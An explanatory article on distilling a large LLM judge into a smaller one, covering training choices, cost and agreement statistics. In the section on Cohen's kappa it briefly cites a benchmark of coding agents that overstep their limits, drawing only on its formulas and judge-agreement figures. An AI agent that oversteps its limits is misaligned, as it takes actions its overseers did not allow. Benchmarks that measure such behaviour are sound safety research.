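# Pairing a Large Judge Model with a Distilled Judge: Design and Validation

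## Why use two judges, one trained to imitate the other?

A judge is a language model that grades the output of another model or system. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, describe how judges fill a gap left by human graders and automatic metrics. Human graders can apply subtle criteria, but they cannot keep up with large numbers of answers. Automatic metrics such as BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text, can score any number of answers, but an open-ended answer often has no single reference to match. A capable language model can apply a grading rule written in plain language to thousands of answers, and people can adapt it to a new task by rewriting the rule.

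Some evaluation systems use two judges. The large judge is a capable and costly model, often available only as a paid online service. The distilled judge is a much smaller model trained to reproduce the large judge's verdicts. The distilled judge does most or all of the grading, while the large judge supplies the training examples, grades the difficult items or checks the distilled judge's verdicts.

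### What a judge returns

The simplest verdict is a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the judge is told to give an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge can instead compare two answers and pick the better one. A comparison always produces a winner, even when both answers are bad, so a search engine needs scores with a cut-off to hide poor results.

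Pass or fail is the other common form, and developers often apply it to a rubric, a list of separate criteria. According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge usually takes one criterion per call, writes a short critique and then returns true or false. A single call can also cover every criterion. With any of these forms, developers may show the judge a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's knowledge is unreliable.

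### Distillation and the three comparisons

Distillation means training one model, often called the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

Two systems from 2026 use a judge trained to imitate a larger one. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built at LinkedIn that grades how well a search result fits a member's query, on a scale from 0 to 4. The large judge was OpenAI's o3, and the distilled judge was an open 8-billion-parameter model trained on 312,000 examples that o3 had graded. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether step-by-step instructions written by a model would work. Its judge lists every "critical failure" that would stop a reader from reaching the goal, and the instructions pass if the list is empty. The researchers collected 73,000 such gradings from GPT-5 and trained How2Judge, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to match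 them.

Neither set of labels shows whether the large judge was right. To check that, developers need a human reference, which is a set of items, usually small, that people have graded. LinkedIn's holds a few hundred examples graded by experts from the product team. Chang and colleagues paid three annotators to label 200 items and took the majority verdict.

Human labels can also be wrong. When o3 disagreed with a human label, LinkedIn's reviewers rechecked the item and often found that o3 had picked up evidence deep in a long profile or job posting that the person had missed. Correcting those labels raised the measured agreement between o3 and the human reference. However, this kind of audit checks only items where the judge and the person disagree, so it misses any mistake they both made.

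Developers can compare the two judges with each other and compare each judge with a human reference. Fidelity is how often the distilled judge matches the large judge's verdict, and accuracy is how often a judge matches the human reference. LinkedIn reports its results in Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two graders, corrected for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. LinkedIn's version also treats a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4.

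| Comparison | Le and colleagues: people search (weighted kappa) | Chang and colleagues: how-to instructions (share of items) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled judge with large judge | 0.81 | 90.5% |
| Large judge with human reference | 0.77 | 83.0% |
| Distilled judge with human reference | 0.73 | 80.5% |
| People with one another | 0.83 | 84.7–88.5% |

The two columns use different measures, so their figures can't be compared directly. In both, the distilled judge agrees more with the large judge than with people, and it agrees with people slightly less than the large judge does. Le and colleagues treat the large judge's agreement with people as the effective upper limit for the distilled judge, since the distilled judge is trained to imitate the large one.

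### Cost and speed

Compared with a grade from LinkedIn's distilled judge, a grade from the large judge costs 92 times as much, and a grade from a person costs at least 154 times as much. The human figure is a minimum because Le and colleagues took it from the lowest rates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with no qualifications required of the workers, whereas product experts built LinkedIn's human reference.

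Human labels can cost far more than a judge model's. Chang and colleagues spent $3,600 to have three annotators label each of their 200 items, or $18 an item. Grading 7,000 items with GPT-5 cost them about $15, or a fifth of a cent each. Human labelling therefore cost about 8,400 times as much per item, which is why the human reference set stays small whichever judge grades most of the items.

Fifteen dollars is not much for a single evaluation, so a team that grades a few thousand answers once a month has little financial reason to train a second judge. Cost matters more at high volume. LinkedIn grades tens of millions of search results a day, and the money that buys ten million grades from its distilled judge would buy only about 109,000 from o3.

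A distilled judge can grade enough results to monitor a live system. LinkedIn uses one to grade a sample of live traffic every day. During one production fault, the share of top-ten results it graded as poor matches rose 40% in a week, while the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications, the closest measure based on user behavior, barely moved.

Newer large judges can cost even more. Li and colleagues paid about $12 per 1,000 judgments for OpenAI's GPT-6, with a median response time of 1.89 seconds. They compared it with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label but writes no text. JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments, 277 times less, and answered in 0.15 seconds. Li and colleagues do not describe JEV as distilled from GPT-6, so these figures show the price gap between an expensive judge and a cheap one but not the effect of distillation.

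In the same comparison, GPT-6's higher price mainly bought accuracy on tasks where a judge has to work out the answer. JEV trailed it by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, but came within three points wherever the verdict could be read directly from the text, as in checking an answer against supplied evidence. Among the large judges, however, price is a poor guide to performance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-6 across the public benchmarks at half the price.

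### When the large judge changes or disappears

Chang and colleagues also distilled GPT-5 to make their evaluation reproducible. They argue that an evaluation cannot be reproduced if it relies only on a company's online model, because outsiders cannot keep a copy of the judge.

Events have proved them right. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists both GPT-5 and o3, the large judges in the two systems above, for shutdown on December 11, 2026. The company gave six months' notice, the minimum it promises for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster retirement. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Everyone else can keep using the distilled judge and any stored verdicts from the large judge, but they can't get the large judge's verdicts on new items to extend the training set or measure the distilled judge's fidelity.

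A provider can also withdraw a model during a study. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve judges on essay scoring and resubmitted the same 12 essays at intervals to check that each judge was still the same model. Between the Portuguese and the English essays, the provider reclassified Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and the service rejected all 12, so the study has no English data for that judge.

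A provider might also change a model without changing its name. Dated versions guard against this, but *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 OpenAI offered them through its interface while Anthropic and Google did not. There is less evidence that silent changes distort results than that providers withdraw models. *LLM Judges as Raters* listed its hypothesis of silent drift as refuted.

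Even when a judge is replaced openly, scores can change while the answers stay the same, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. A newer judge is also not reliably better. Of the upgrades they tested from one version to the next, only the step from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open models, brought a robust gain. Successive releases of the MiniMax models did not.

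*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found, over 14,882 judge calls, that a new judge differs from the old one by more than a constant shift in scores. Items can trade places in the ranking, and the new judge can fail to separate items that the old one told apart. A constant correction would repair a uniform shift, but no overall adjustment restores the old order in these cases.

A distilled judge with open weights avoids most of this. Its owner can store the exact version, fix the settings that control randomness in its output, and get the same verdict on the same item years later. Chang and colleagues planned to release How2Judge's weights for that purpose. But the judge can also repeat the same error every time. It has to learn whatever its original training did not supply from the large judge's labels, including their mistakes, and once frozen it does not improve when the material it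 grades changes.

### Four ways to arrange the pair

Developers who want the low price of one judge and the accuracy of the other have four main options.

The simplest pairing is replacement with spot checks, in which the distilled judge grades everything and people or the large judge regrade a sample to see whether its verdicts still hold. LinkedIn, the large-scale example, set a target kappa of at least 0.7 against the human reference and moved routine grading to the distilled judge.

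A cascade keeps the large judge in regular use. The cheap judge grades every item and gives each verdict a confidence score. Items that score below a set confidence threshold go to the large judge, whose verdict is final. Li and colleagues ran JEV and GPT-6 this way and matched GPT-6's accuracy at lower cost, though they saved less on harder material.

Statistical correction suits a team that needs an average, such as the share of answers that pass, and doesn't need to fix individual verdicts. The distilled judge grades every answer, a more trusted grader regrades a random sample, and the team adjusts the overall average by the difference between the two graders' averages on that sample. If the distilled judge passes 70% of all answers, but its pass rate on the sample is 5 points higher than the trusted grader's, the corrected estimate is 65%. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method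 for making this kind of correction, also gives the margin of error.

With two judges, developers can also use the distilled judge for training, which requires a very large number of gradings, and the large judge only for testing the finished model. Chang and colleagues trained three models with How2Judge's verdicts as part of the reward. The gains persisted when GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded the results. Gemini's verdict is more informative because How2Judge learned from GPT-5 and could have passed GPT-5's errors on to the trained models.

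### Other designs with the same name

No standard framework goes by the name "dual-judge", and several designs that use it, or something close to it, involve no distillation.

Some dual-judge designs pair two scoring methods. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) presents DualJudge, which has a single model grade an answer twice, once with an overall score and once criterion by criterion, and blends the two results. *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on AI systems that read traffic signs, uses a "dual-judge evaluation protocol" that pairs a 0-to-10 score with a strict yes-or-no check against a legal reference.

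Others use two frontier models, the most capable of their time. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests how AI advice treats a user's professed religion, had Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each grade nearly 100,000 items and averaged their verdicts. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) had a Claude model and a GPT model grade independently and sent a round to a human auditor when the two disagreed on more than 25% of it.

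Two judges can also have different personas. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) studies a debate between a "General Public" judge and a "Critic" whose instructions encourage it to disagree. The General Public judge's final position becomes the verdict. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes MAJ-EVAL, a system that assigns roles such as clinician and teacher and has groups of them debate before another model combines their views.

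In these designs, neither judge is trained on the other's verdicts. When models from two companies agree, they have reached the verdict separately, though they may still share an error. Developers train a distilled judge to agree with its large judge, so agreement between those two doesn't show that they reached the verdict separately.

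## How is a judge trained to imitate another judge?

Most distilled judges learn by supervised fine-tuning. Developers give a small model the grading instructions and an answer, then adjust its weights to make it more likely to write what the large judge wrote about that answer. They repeat this over thousands of examples. Most of the work is in deciding beforehand what the verdicts should mean and which items to grade. A mistake in either decision affects the whole training set, and fixing it can mean paying for new labels.

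### The first distilled judges

Distilled judges from 2023 set the pattern for this training. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of answers from five open models and trained a LLaMA model on 300,000 of those comparisons. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used GPT-4 as the large judge and drew answers from 11 models. Its 100,000 training examples cost about $4,000.

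In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a judge that could apply rubrics that were not in its training data. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five answers to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. Each label was the score GPT-4 had been asked to aim for, not a grade given to a finished answer, so an answer meant to deserve a 2 kept that label even if it was closer to a 3.

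### Settling the rubric and checking the large judge

Developers start with the rubric because every later label depends on it. If people can't apply it consistently, there is no clear standard for checking the large judge's verdicts.

In pilot studies for How2Judge, which checks how-to instructions for critical failures, Chang and colleagues found that some annotators flagged every difference from the reference instructions, while others missed obvious failures in text that read smoothly. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was only 0.27. After the researchers added examples to the annotators' training materials and picked the three annotators who did best on a short test, alpha rose to 0.59. They then compared five candidate large judges with the annotators' majority verdicts. Agreement ranged from 76.5% to 83.0%, and they chose the highest scorer, GPT-5.

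LinkedIn's team revised its rubric and its human labels together. In their system, o3 grades attributes such as job title and location separately, and fixed rules combine the grades into a final score. Le and colleagues tracked o3's agreement with the product experts in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

| Change | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| First version of the written policy | 0.67 |
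| Corrected human labels that o3's disagreements had exposed as wrong | 0.71 |
| Clarified how to grade people's names, after annotators disagreed | 0.73 |
| Revised industry scoring, after o3 invented details that members had supposedly declared | 0.75 |
| Revised the policy again after human feedback | 0.77 |

None of these steps retrained o3. The largest gain came from changing the human labels, which is legitimate if the labels were wrong but doesn't mean o3 improved. The team also used the same few hundred examples to find problems and to measure progress, so 0.77 may overstate how well o3 would agree with experts on new items.

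### Choosing items and collecting verdicts

A distilled judge needs to see bad answers as well as good ones. Chang and colleagues collected instructions from 14 models, ranging from unfinished versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to GPT-5. LinkedIn sampled real searches and added conversational requests like those it hoped to support, such as "Who can help me with mortgage in the Bay Area".

The large judge then grades everything, and some of its verdicts change from one run to the next. Many judges also favor the first answer. To limit this, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and dropped the pairs on which its verdict changed. Zhu and colleagues instead added a copy of each example with the answers and scores swapped. In a test with 3,500 examples, this raised the share of verdicts unchanged by a swap from 73.5% to 78.9%, but raised agreement with GPT-4 by only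 0.6 points.

Chang and colleagues ran GPT-5 twice on each item and kept only the items that got the same verdict both times. In *SRR-Judge*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade the individual steps of an AI agent searching the web. They ran their large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, five times and took the majority rating.

Running the large judge repeatedly reveals random errors but not errors it makes every time. Dropping the items on which its verdict varies also removes many borderline cases, so the distilled judge trains on fewer of them. To catch consistent errors, developers need outside information. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the agent's final answer was correct and removed searches where the average step rating conflicted with the outcome, such as highly rated searches that ended in a wrong answer.

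The researchers' distilled judge gave ratings that tracked correct answers better than DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings did. This is encouraging, but they had filtered the training data using the same kind of evidence they used in the test.

### Verdicts with or without reasons

Developers can train the small model on the large judge's verdicts alone or include its explanations. If the small model learns to write an explanation before its verdict, it can use that explanation to reach the verdict. Putting the verdict first lets developers stop the model there and save time.

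Zhu and colleagues tested both orders with a 7-billion-parameter judge. It agreed with GPT-4 75.9% of the time with the score first and 75.5% with the explanation first. Explaining first made the judge's position bias less lopsided, cutting the gap between how often it leaned toward the first answer and how often it leaned toward the second from 13.1 percentage points to 4.5. The researchers still put the score first because it was much faster. On eight graphics processors, the judge graded 5,000 pairs in three minutes without explanations and 50 minutes with them.

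*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared writing the critique before and after the verdict in judges that supply rewards for training another model. It recommends writing the critique after, which gave better results on three of four benchmarks when the judge and the model it trained were both 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. But each gain was below 0.01, and the loss on the fourth benchmark was 0.035, so writing the critique first did slightly better on average. Neither experiment gives a strong reason to prefer one order on accuracy alone.

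Explanations can also help train a judge that never writes any itself. LinkedIn distilled its 8-billion-parameter judge again, into a much smaller model that scores search results while a member waits. The team trained that model with written explanations but had it return a single token, the smallest unit of text a language model produces. The model has to handle more than 10,000 queries a second, which leaves no time to write explanations.

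### Hard labels or probabilities

A hard label records only the verdict. A soft label records how likely the large judge was to give each verdict.

Suppose the large judge passes an answer in four runs out of five. The hard label is "pass", and the soft label is 0.8. Let *q* be the probability that the small model gives to "pass". Training on the hard label minimizes −log *q*, which pushes *q* toward 1. Training on the soft label minimizes −(0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*)), which is lowest when *q* is 0.8, so the small model learns that this is a close case.

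Even so, the judges described here mostly learn from hard labels. A paid online model may return only text, not probabilities. If it reasons before answering, the probability of its final word also depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run. Developers can estimate a soft label by running the judge several times, but each run adds to the cost. Zhang and colleagues ran the judge five times but kept only the majority rating, which discards the difference between a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote.

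### Text generator or classifier

How2Judge and LinkedIn's 8-billion-parameter judge both generate text, so developers can reuse the large judge's prompt and output format, as LinkedIn did, and people can read any explanation the judge gives. A text generator can also apply a new rubric placed in its prompt, as Prometheus does. But it may fail to give a usable verdict. Vicuna-13B, an open model of the kind Zhu and colleagues started from, failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of their test questions before fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned judges always produced one.

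A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, so it always returns a valid one. It is usually smaller and faster, but it can't explain its choice and generally needs retraining for a new rubric.

*DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to check claims by breaking them into questions, replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight small classifiers. The classifiers share one base model of about 400 million parameters, and each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that can be trained without changing the base model. Each learned from 1,200 to 250,000 of the large judge's earlier verdicts, depending on the task. Training all eight took about 24 hours on one H100 processor.

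The student can be an even smaller model called a probe, a classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge decides whether a source text supports an answer, and the probe learns from its yes-or-no verdicts. The judge also writes a reason for each verdict, but the probe isn't trained on the reasons.

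### Balancing the scores and keeping test items out

In real data, some scores are often far more common than others. If 90% of search results are good, a judge that calls everything good will be right 90% of the time and catch no bad results. Developers therefore add examples of rare scores or remove examples of common ones.

Balancing the scores in a training set can mean discarding much of the data. Kim and colleagues trained a comparison model using an existing set of 67,500 graded answers, most of which had the top score. Keeping an equal number of answers for each of the five scores left only 30,000.

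Zhang and colleagues had only nine examples of the lowest rating. They created 10,000 more by attaching unrelated next steps to real searches and asking DeepSeek-V3.1 to grade them. A step from a different search is easy to spot, though, so these examples may teach the judge little about subtler failures.

Before training, developers also remove any items that appear in the test set, since a judge could score well on those by memorizing the answers. Chang and colleagues removed everything that overlapped with their 200 human-labeled items. Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus on 50 new rubrics as well as new answers, to see whether it could apply criteria it had not trained on.

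The test items also need to be as hard as the real ones. Wang and colleagues began with 2,500 human-labeled comparisons and kept 1,000 after removing those on which annotators strongly disagreed. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test is a weaker measure of performance on difficult cases.

### Fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues calculated Prometheus's training error only on the feedback and score, because the model graded poorly when they also trained it to reproduce the instructions.

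A larger student can make up for a shortage of examples. Zhu and colleagues trained judges of three sizes on 3,500 to 100,000 examples. The 33-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of items after 3,500 examples, while the 7-billion-parameter judge reached 83.7% after all 100,000. With the full training set, the larger judge reached 90.1%. But a larger judge costs more every time it runs, whereas developers pay for extra labels once.

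LinkedIn's team kept its student at 8 billion parameters and changed the data and training method. Le and colleagues report four versions of the judge for people search:

| Version | Kappa with experts | F1 on poor results |
|---|---|---|
| 157,000 examples, trained with LoRA | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Added examples of grades 0–3, for 230,000 in total | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.81 |
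| Improved the large judge and used 312,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.85 |

F1 combines the share of the judge's "poor" verdicts that were correct and the share of poor results it found. The last kappa is 0.735 before rounding; Le and colleagues report it elsewhere as 0.73.

Adding examples of the lower grades barely changed kappa but made the judge noticeably better at finding poor results. A team that looked only at kappa might have decided the extra labels weren't worth buying.

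The biggest gain came from full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights. This result comes from one comparison on one task, and a larger LoRA adapter might have closed some of the gap. The final version changed both the large judge and the amount of data, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

Chang and colleagues trained How2Judge more simply. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on about 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts for three epochs, or complete passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 0.000005, and the model processed 64 examples at a time. The recipe evidently works, but they published it without comparing alternatives, so it is unclear which parts of it matter.

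At the price they paid for GPT-5, grading 73,000 items twice would cost about $310, as much as running their 7,000-item benchmark 21 times.

### What has changed since 2023

Labels have become much cheaper. Zhu and colleagues paid about 4 cents per training example to use GPT-4, while Chang and colleagues paid about a fifth of a cent per verdict to use GPT-5. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the lower price helps explain why researchers can now afford to grade every item two or five times.

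Distilled judges have also become more flexible. According to its model card, *prometheus 7b v2.0*, a successor to Prometheus, can score single answers and compare pairs of answers. Its developers combined the weights of models trained for each format and found that this improved performance on both. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) presents Themis, a judge distilled from GPT-4 that uses different grading instructions for different kinds of request. Themis came close to GPT-4's accuracy and cost much less to run, but its developers list the quality of model-written training data as an unsolved problem.

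The training method has changed the most. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train judges that compare two answers. The judge writes its own reasoning and earns a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. It no longer has to copy another model's wording, but the reward doesn't take into account any explanation that came with the label. Developers can also combine imitation with reinforcement learning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges that learned from the large judge's outputs before reinforcement learning agreed with the large judge more than judges trained by reinforcement learning alone. LinkedIn's judge and How2Judge still rely on supervised fine-tuning, much as the 2023 judges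 did.

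## How is agreement between the two judges measured?

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Between a large judge and the judge distilled from it, raw agreement is the same as fidelity. It is easy to calculate and explain, but it depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Two judges that each pass 95% of answers will agree about 90% of the time even if they choose which answers to fail at random.

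Other statistics correct for chance agreement, account for the size of a disagreement, or compare rankings of models instead of single verdicts. The right choice depends on how the distilled judge is used. A team that uses it to catch bad answers needs to know how many of the answers rejected by the large judge it also rejects. For a leaderboard, the team needs to know whether both judges put the models in the same order.

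### Cohen's kappa

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, gives the standard formula for Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept its pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Pₑ is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. Kappa is negative when the judges agree less often than they would by chance.

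Suppose the two judges grade 1,000 answers in each of two test sets:

| | Set with few failures | Evenly split set |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass | 880 | 450 |
| Both judges fail | 20 | 450 |
| Only the large judge passes | 50 | 50 |
| Only the distilled judge passes | 50 | 50 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 87% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |

In the set with few failures, each judge passes 930 answers and fails 70, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07², or about 87%. Perfect agreement would be 13 percentage points above chance, but the judges' agreement is only three points above it. In the evenly split set, their agreement is 40 points above chance, out of a possible 50.

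*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) reports an example of this with real judges. Twelve models were given ethical dilemmas from medicine, law, finance and national security, and three judges decided whether each recommended action matched the professional standard, partly matched it or didn't match. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of the answers, but their kappa was only 0.45. For ten of the 12 models, more than 90% of the answers matched the standard. Solving the kappa formula for the agreement expected by chance gives about 83%.

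Similar raw agreement can come with a much higher kappa. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, two judges each agreed with a third, GPT-5.4, on 91.9% to 96.9% of verdicts, with kappas of 0.83 to 0.94. Kappas that high are possible at this level of agreement only if the verdicts were far more evenly divided.

### Rare failures

When most items get the same verdict, the agreement expected by chance is so close to the observed agreement that a few items can change kappa a lot. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this "high-agreement, low-κ paradox" to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge matched the researchers' labels on 102 of 105 responses but had a kappa of 0, because it called every response faithful and missed all three that the researchers had marked as inaccurate. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*,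 Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and slightly below 0 on two rare kinds.

Precision and recall for each verdict show how often the judges agree on failures and on passes. Recall on failures is the share of items the large judge fails that the distilled judge also fails. Precision on failures is the share of items the distilled judge fails that the large judge also fails. In the set with few failures, both are 20 out of 70, or 29%, while precision and recall on passes are both 95%. In the evenly split set, all four are 90%. The kappa of 0.23 for the set with few failures therefore reflects a real problem, since the distilled judge passes 50 of the 70 items the large judge fails.

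Some researchers replace kappa when one verdict is rare. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are imbalanced by design, and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. With two possible verdicts, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of the judges' pass rates, so it equals 2Pₒ − 1, where Pₒ is the observed agreement. AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average of the two pass rates.

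PABAK is 0.80 for both of the test sets above. AC1 is 0.80 for the evenly split set and 0.89 for the set with few failures, even though the judge misses 71% of the failures in the latter. A team can use either statistic to check that its annotators agree on an imbalanced set, but both are poor measures of a judge used mainly to find rare failures.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the recall for each class. This gives 62% for the set with few failures and 90% for the evenly split one. The paper argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right label is known. In a fidelity test, the large judge's verdict is the target even if it is wrong, so the argument applies there too.

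Balanced accuracy also stays the same when only the mix of items changes. Suppose a distilled judge matches 90% of the large judge's passes and 90% of its failures. Its kappa is 0.80 if the large judge fails half the items but 0.51 if it fails 7% of them, even though the match rates are the same. This makes kappas hard to compare across test sets with different failure rates. Precision on failures also drops, from 90% to 40%, because out of 1,000 answers the distilled judge fails 93 that the large judge passed and only 63 that it failed. A team that has a person review every flagged answer would notice the drop.

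Small test sets make these problems worse. If the large judge fails 7% of 200 items, recall on failures is calculated from only 14 answers, and each answer changes it by about seven percentage points. Developers can add more failures to the test set and report the results for each verdict separately, but they then have to reweight the results to estimate precision or raw agreement on real traffic.

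### Scores, panels and strictness

For scores, developers can use weighted kappa, as LinkedIn did, to penalize large disagreements more than small ones:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of items that one judge scored *i* and the other scored *j*, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that disagreement. Linear weights use the distance between the scores, and quadratic weights use its square. On LinkedIn's 0-to-4 scale, the penalty for a 3 against a 4 is 1 with either weighting, but the penalty for a 0 against a 4 is 4 with linear weights and 16 with quadratic weights. The two weightings can give quite different kappas, so a reported weighted kappa means little unless the developers say which weights they used.

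Weighted kappa can still be misleadingly low when one score dominates. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions, two sets of ratings for the form of a summary matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was still −0.11 with either kind of weight, because the great majority of the ratings were the same score.

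Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently a group of graders applies a scale. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the graders' labels were shuffled together. It can handle any number of graders, ordered scores and missing labels, so it suits a panel of annotators or several runs of one judge. For two judges with equal pass rates, it is almost identical to kappa (0.23 and 0.80 in the two cases of the worked example). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha for its panel and kappa for each pair of judges. It also reports raw agreement, because alpha and kappa can be low when most labels fall in one category, even if the judges usually match.

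Mean offset shows whether the distilled judge is stricter or more lenient than the large one, which the statistics above do not. It is the distilled judge's average score minus the large judge's, or the difference in pass rates when the verdicts are pass or fail. In the worked example it is zero, because the 50 disagreements in each direction cancel. If the distilled judge had instead passed all 100 disputed answers, raw agreement would still be 90%, but its pass rate would be 10 points higher than the large judge's.

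Offset can matter more than a small difference in kappa. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) chose GPT-5.4 as its judge, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a slightly higher kappa with legal experts (0.726, against 0.715 for GPT-5.4). GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 1.3 items for every one it wrongly passed, while the Gemini and Claude judges wrongly failed more than three. GPT-5.4 also passed 66.3% of items, close to the experts' 67.7%.

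The benchmark needed balanced errors because an answer must pass every item on its rubric. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of items at random, a perfect answer has a 54% chance of passing a 20-item rubric.

### Agreement on rankings

A leaderboard ranks models, and two judges can produce the same ranking while disagreeing about many of the answers. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho measure how similar two rankings are. Tau is the number of pairs of models that the judges put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Rho is the correlation between the models' positions in the two rankings. Both are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

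Wang and Deng (2026), in *DashArena*, report both kinds of agreement for a distilled judge. They had AI models build interactive data dashboards and used Claude Opus 4.6 as the large judge to compare the dashboards in pairs. They then trained DashJudge-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 255 of Opus's verdicts.

DashJudge-8B gave the same verdict as the large judge on 40 of the 45 pairs held back from training (88.9%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 95%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs came from only 20 tasks.

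Agreement also depends on how clear-cut the items are. Three people labeled each of 100 other pairs, and Wang and Deng compared DashJudge-8B with the majority on 99 of them. The judge agreed with the majority on 79.8% of pairs overall, on 92.3% of those where all three people gave the same label, and on only 66.0% of those where they split two to one. The same judge would have scored much higher on a test set of easy pairs.

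Position bias may barely affect agreement, as Zhu and colleagues found when they added swapped training examples. When Wang and Deng left out such examples, DashJudge-8B's agreement with people fell by only one point, but its verdicts stayed the same after the dashboards switched places only 83.8% of the time, down from 93.9%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose verdicts were not used in the training, served as a second judge to test the ranking. It gave the same label as DashJudge-8B on 81.6% of pairs. The judges ranked eight systems, seven models and a set of dashboards made by people, which form 28 pairs of systems. They put 26 of those pairs in the same order and two in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau was (26 − 2)/28, or 0.857. Rankings based on 50 randomly chosen tasks had an average tau of 0.867 with DashJudge-8B's full ranking on 120 tasks. Changing the judge therefore altered the ranking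 about as much as reducing the number of tasks from 120 to 50.

Rankings can stay the same despite this much disagreement because random errors affect every model alike. Suppose the large judge passes 70% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's. A distilled judge that reverses one verdict in ten at random would pass about 66% of A's answers and 58% of B's. The gap narrows, but A stays ahead. With 1,000 answers per model, chance would typically move each rate by only about a point.

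Errors that favor one model don't cancel out. Suppose a different distilled judge matches the large judge on every model A answer but passes three in ten of the model B answers that the large judge failed. B's pass rate rises from 60% to 72%, putting it ahead of A. Yet this judge agrees with the large judge on 94% of all answers, compared with 90% for the judge that made random errors.

Independent judges often disagree on single items in ways that barely change how they rank models. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow many instructions at once, three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, but their kappas on single items were only 0.53 to 0.64. The benchmark calculates kappa only on items that needed a judge. Code decides the rest, so including them would have added thousands of guaranteed matches.

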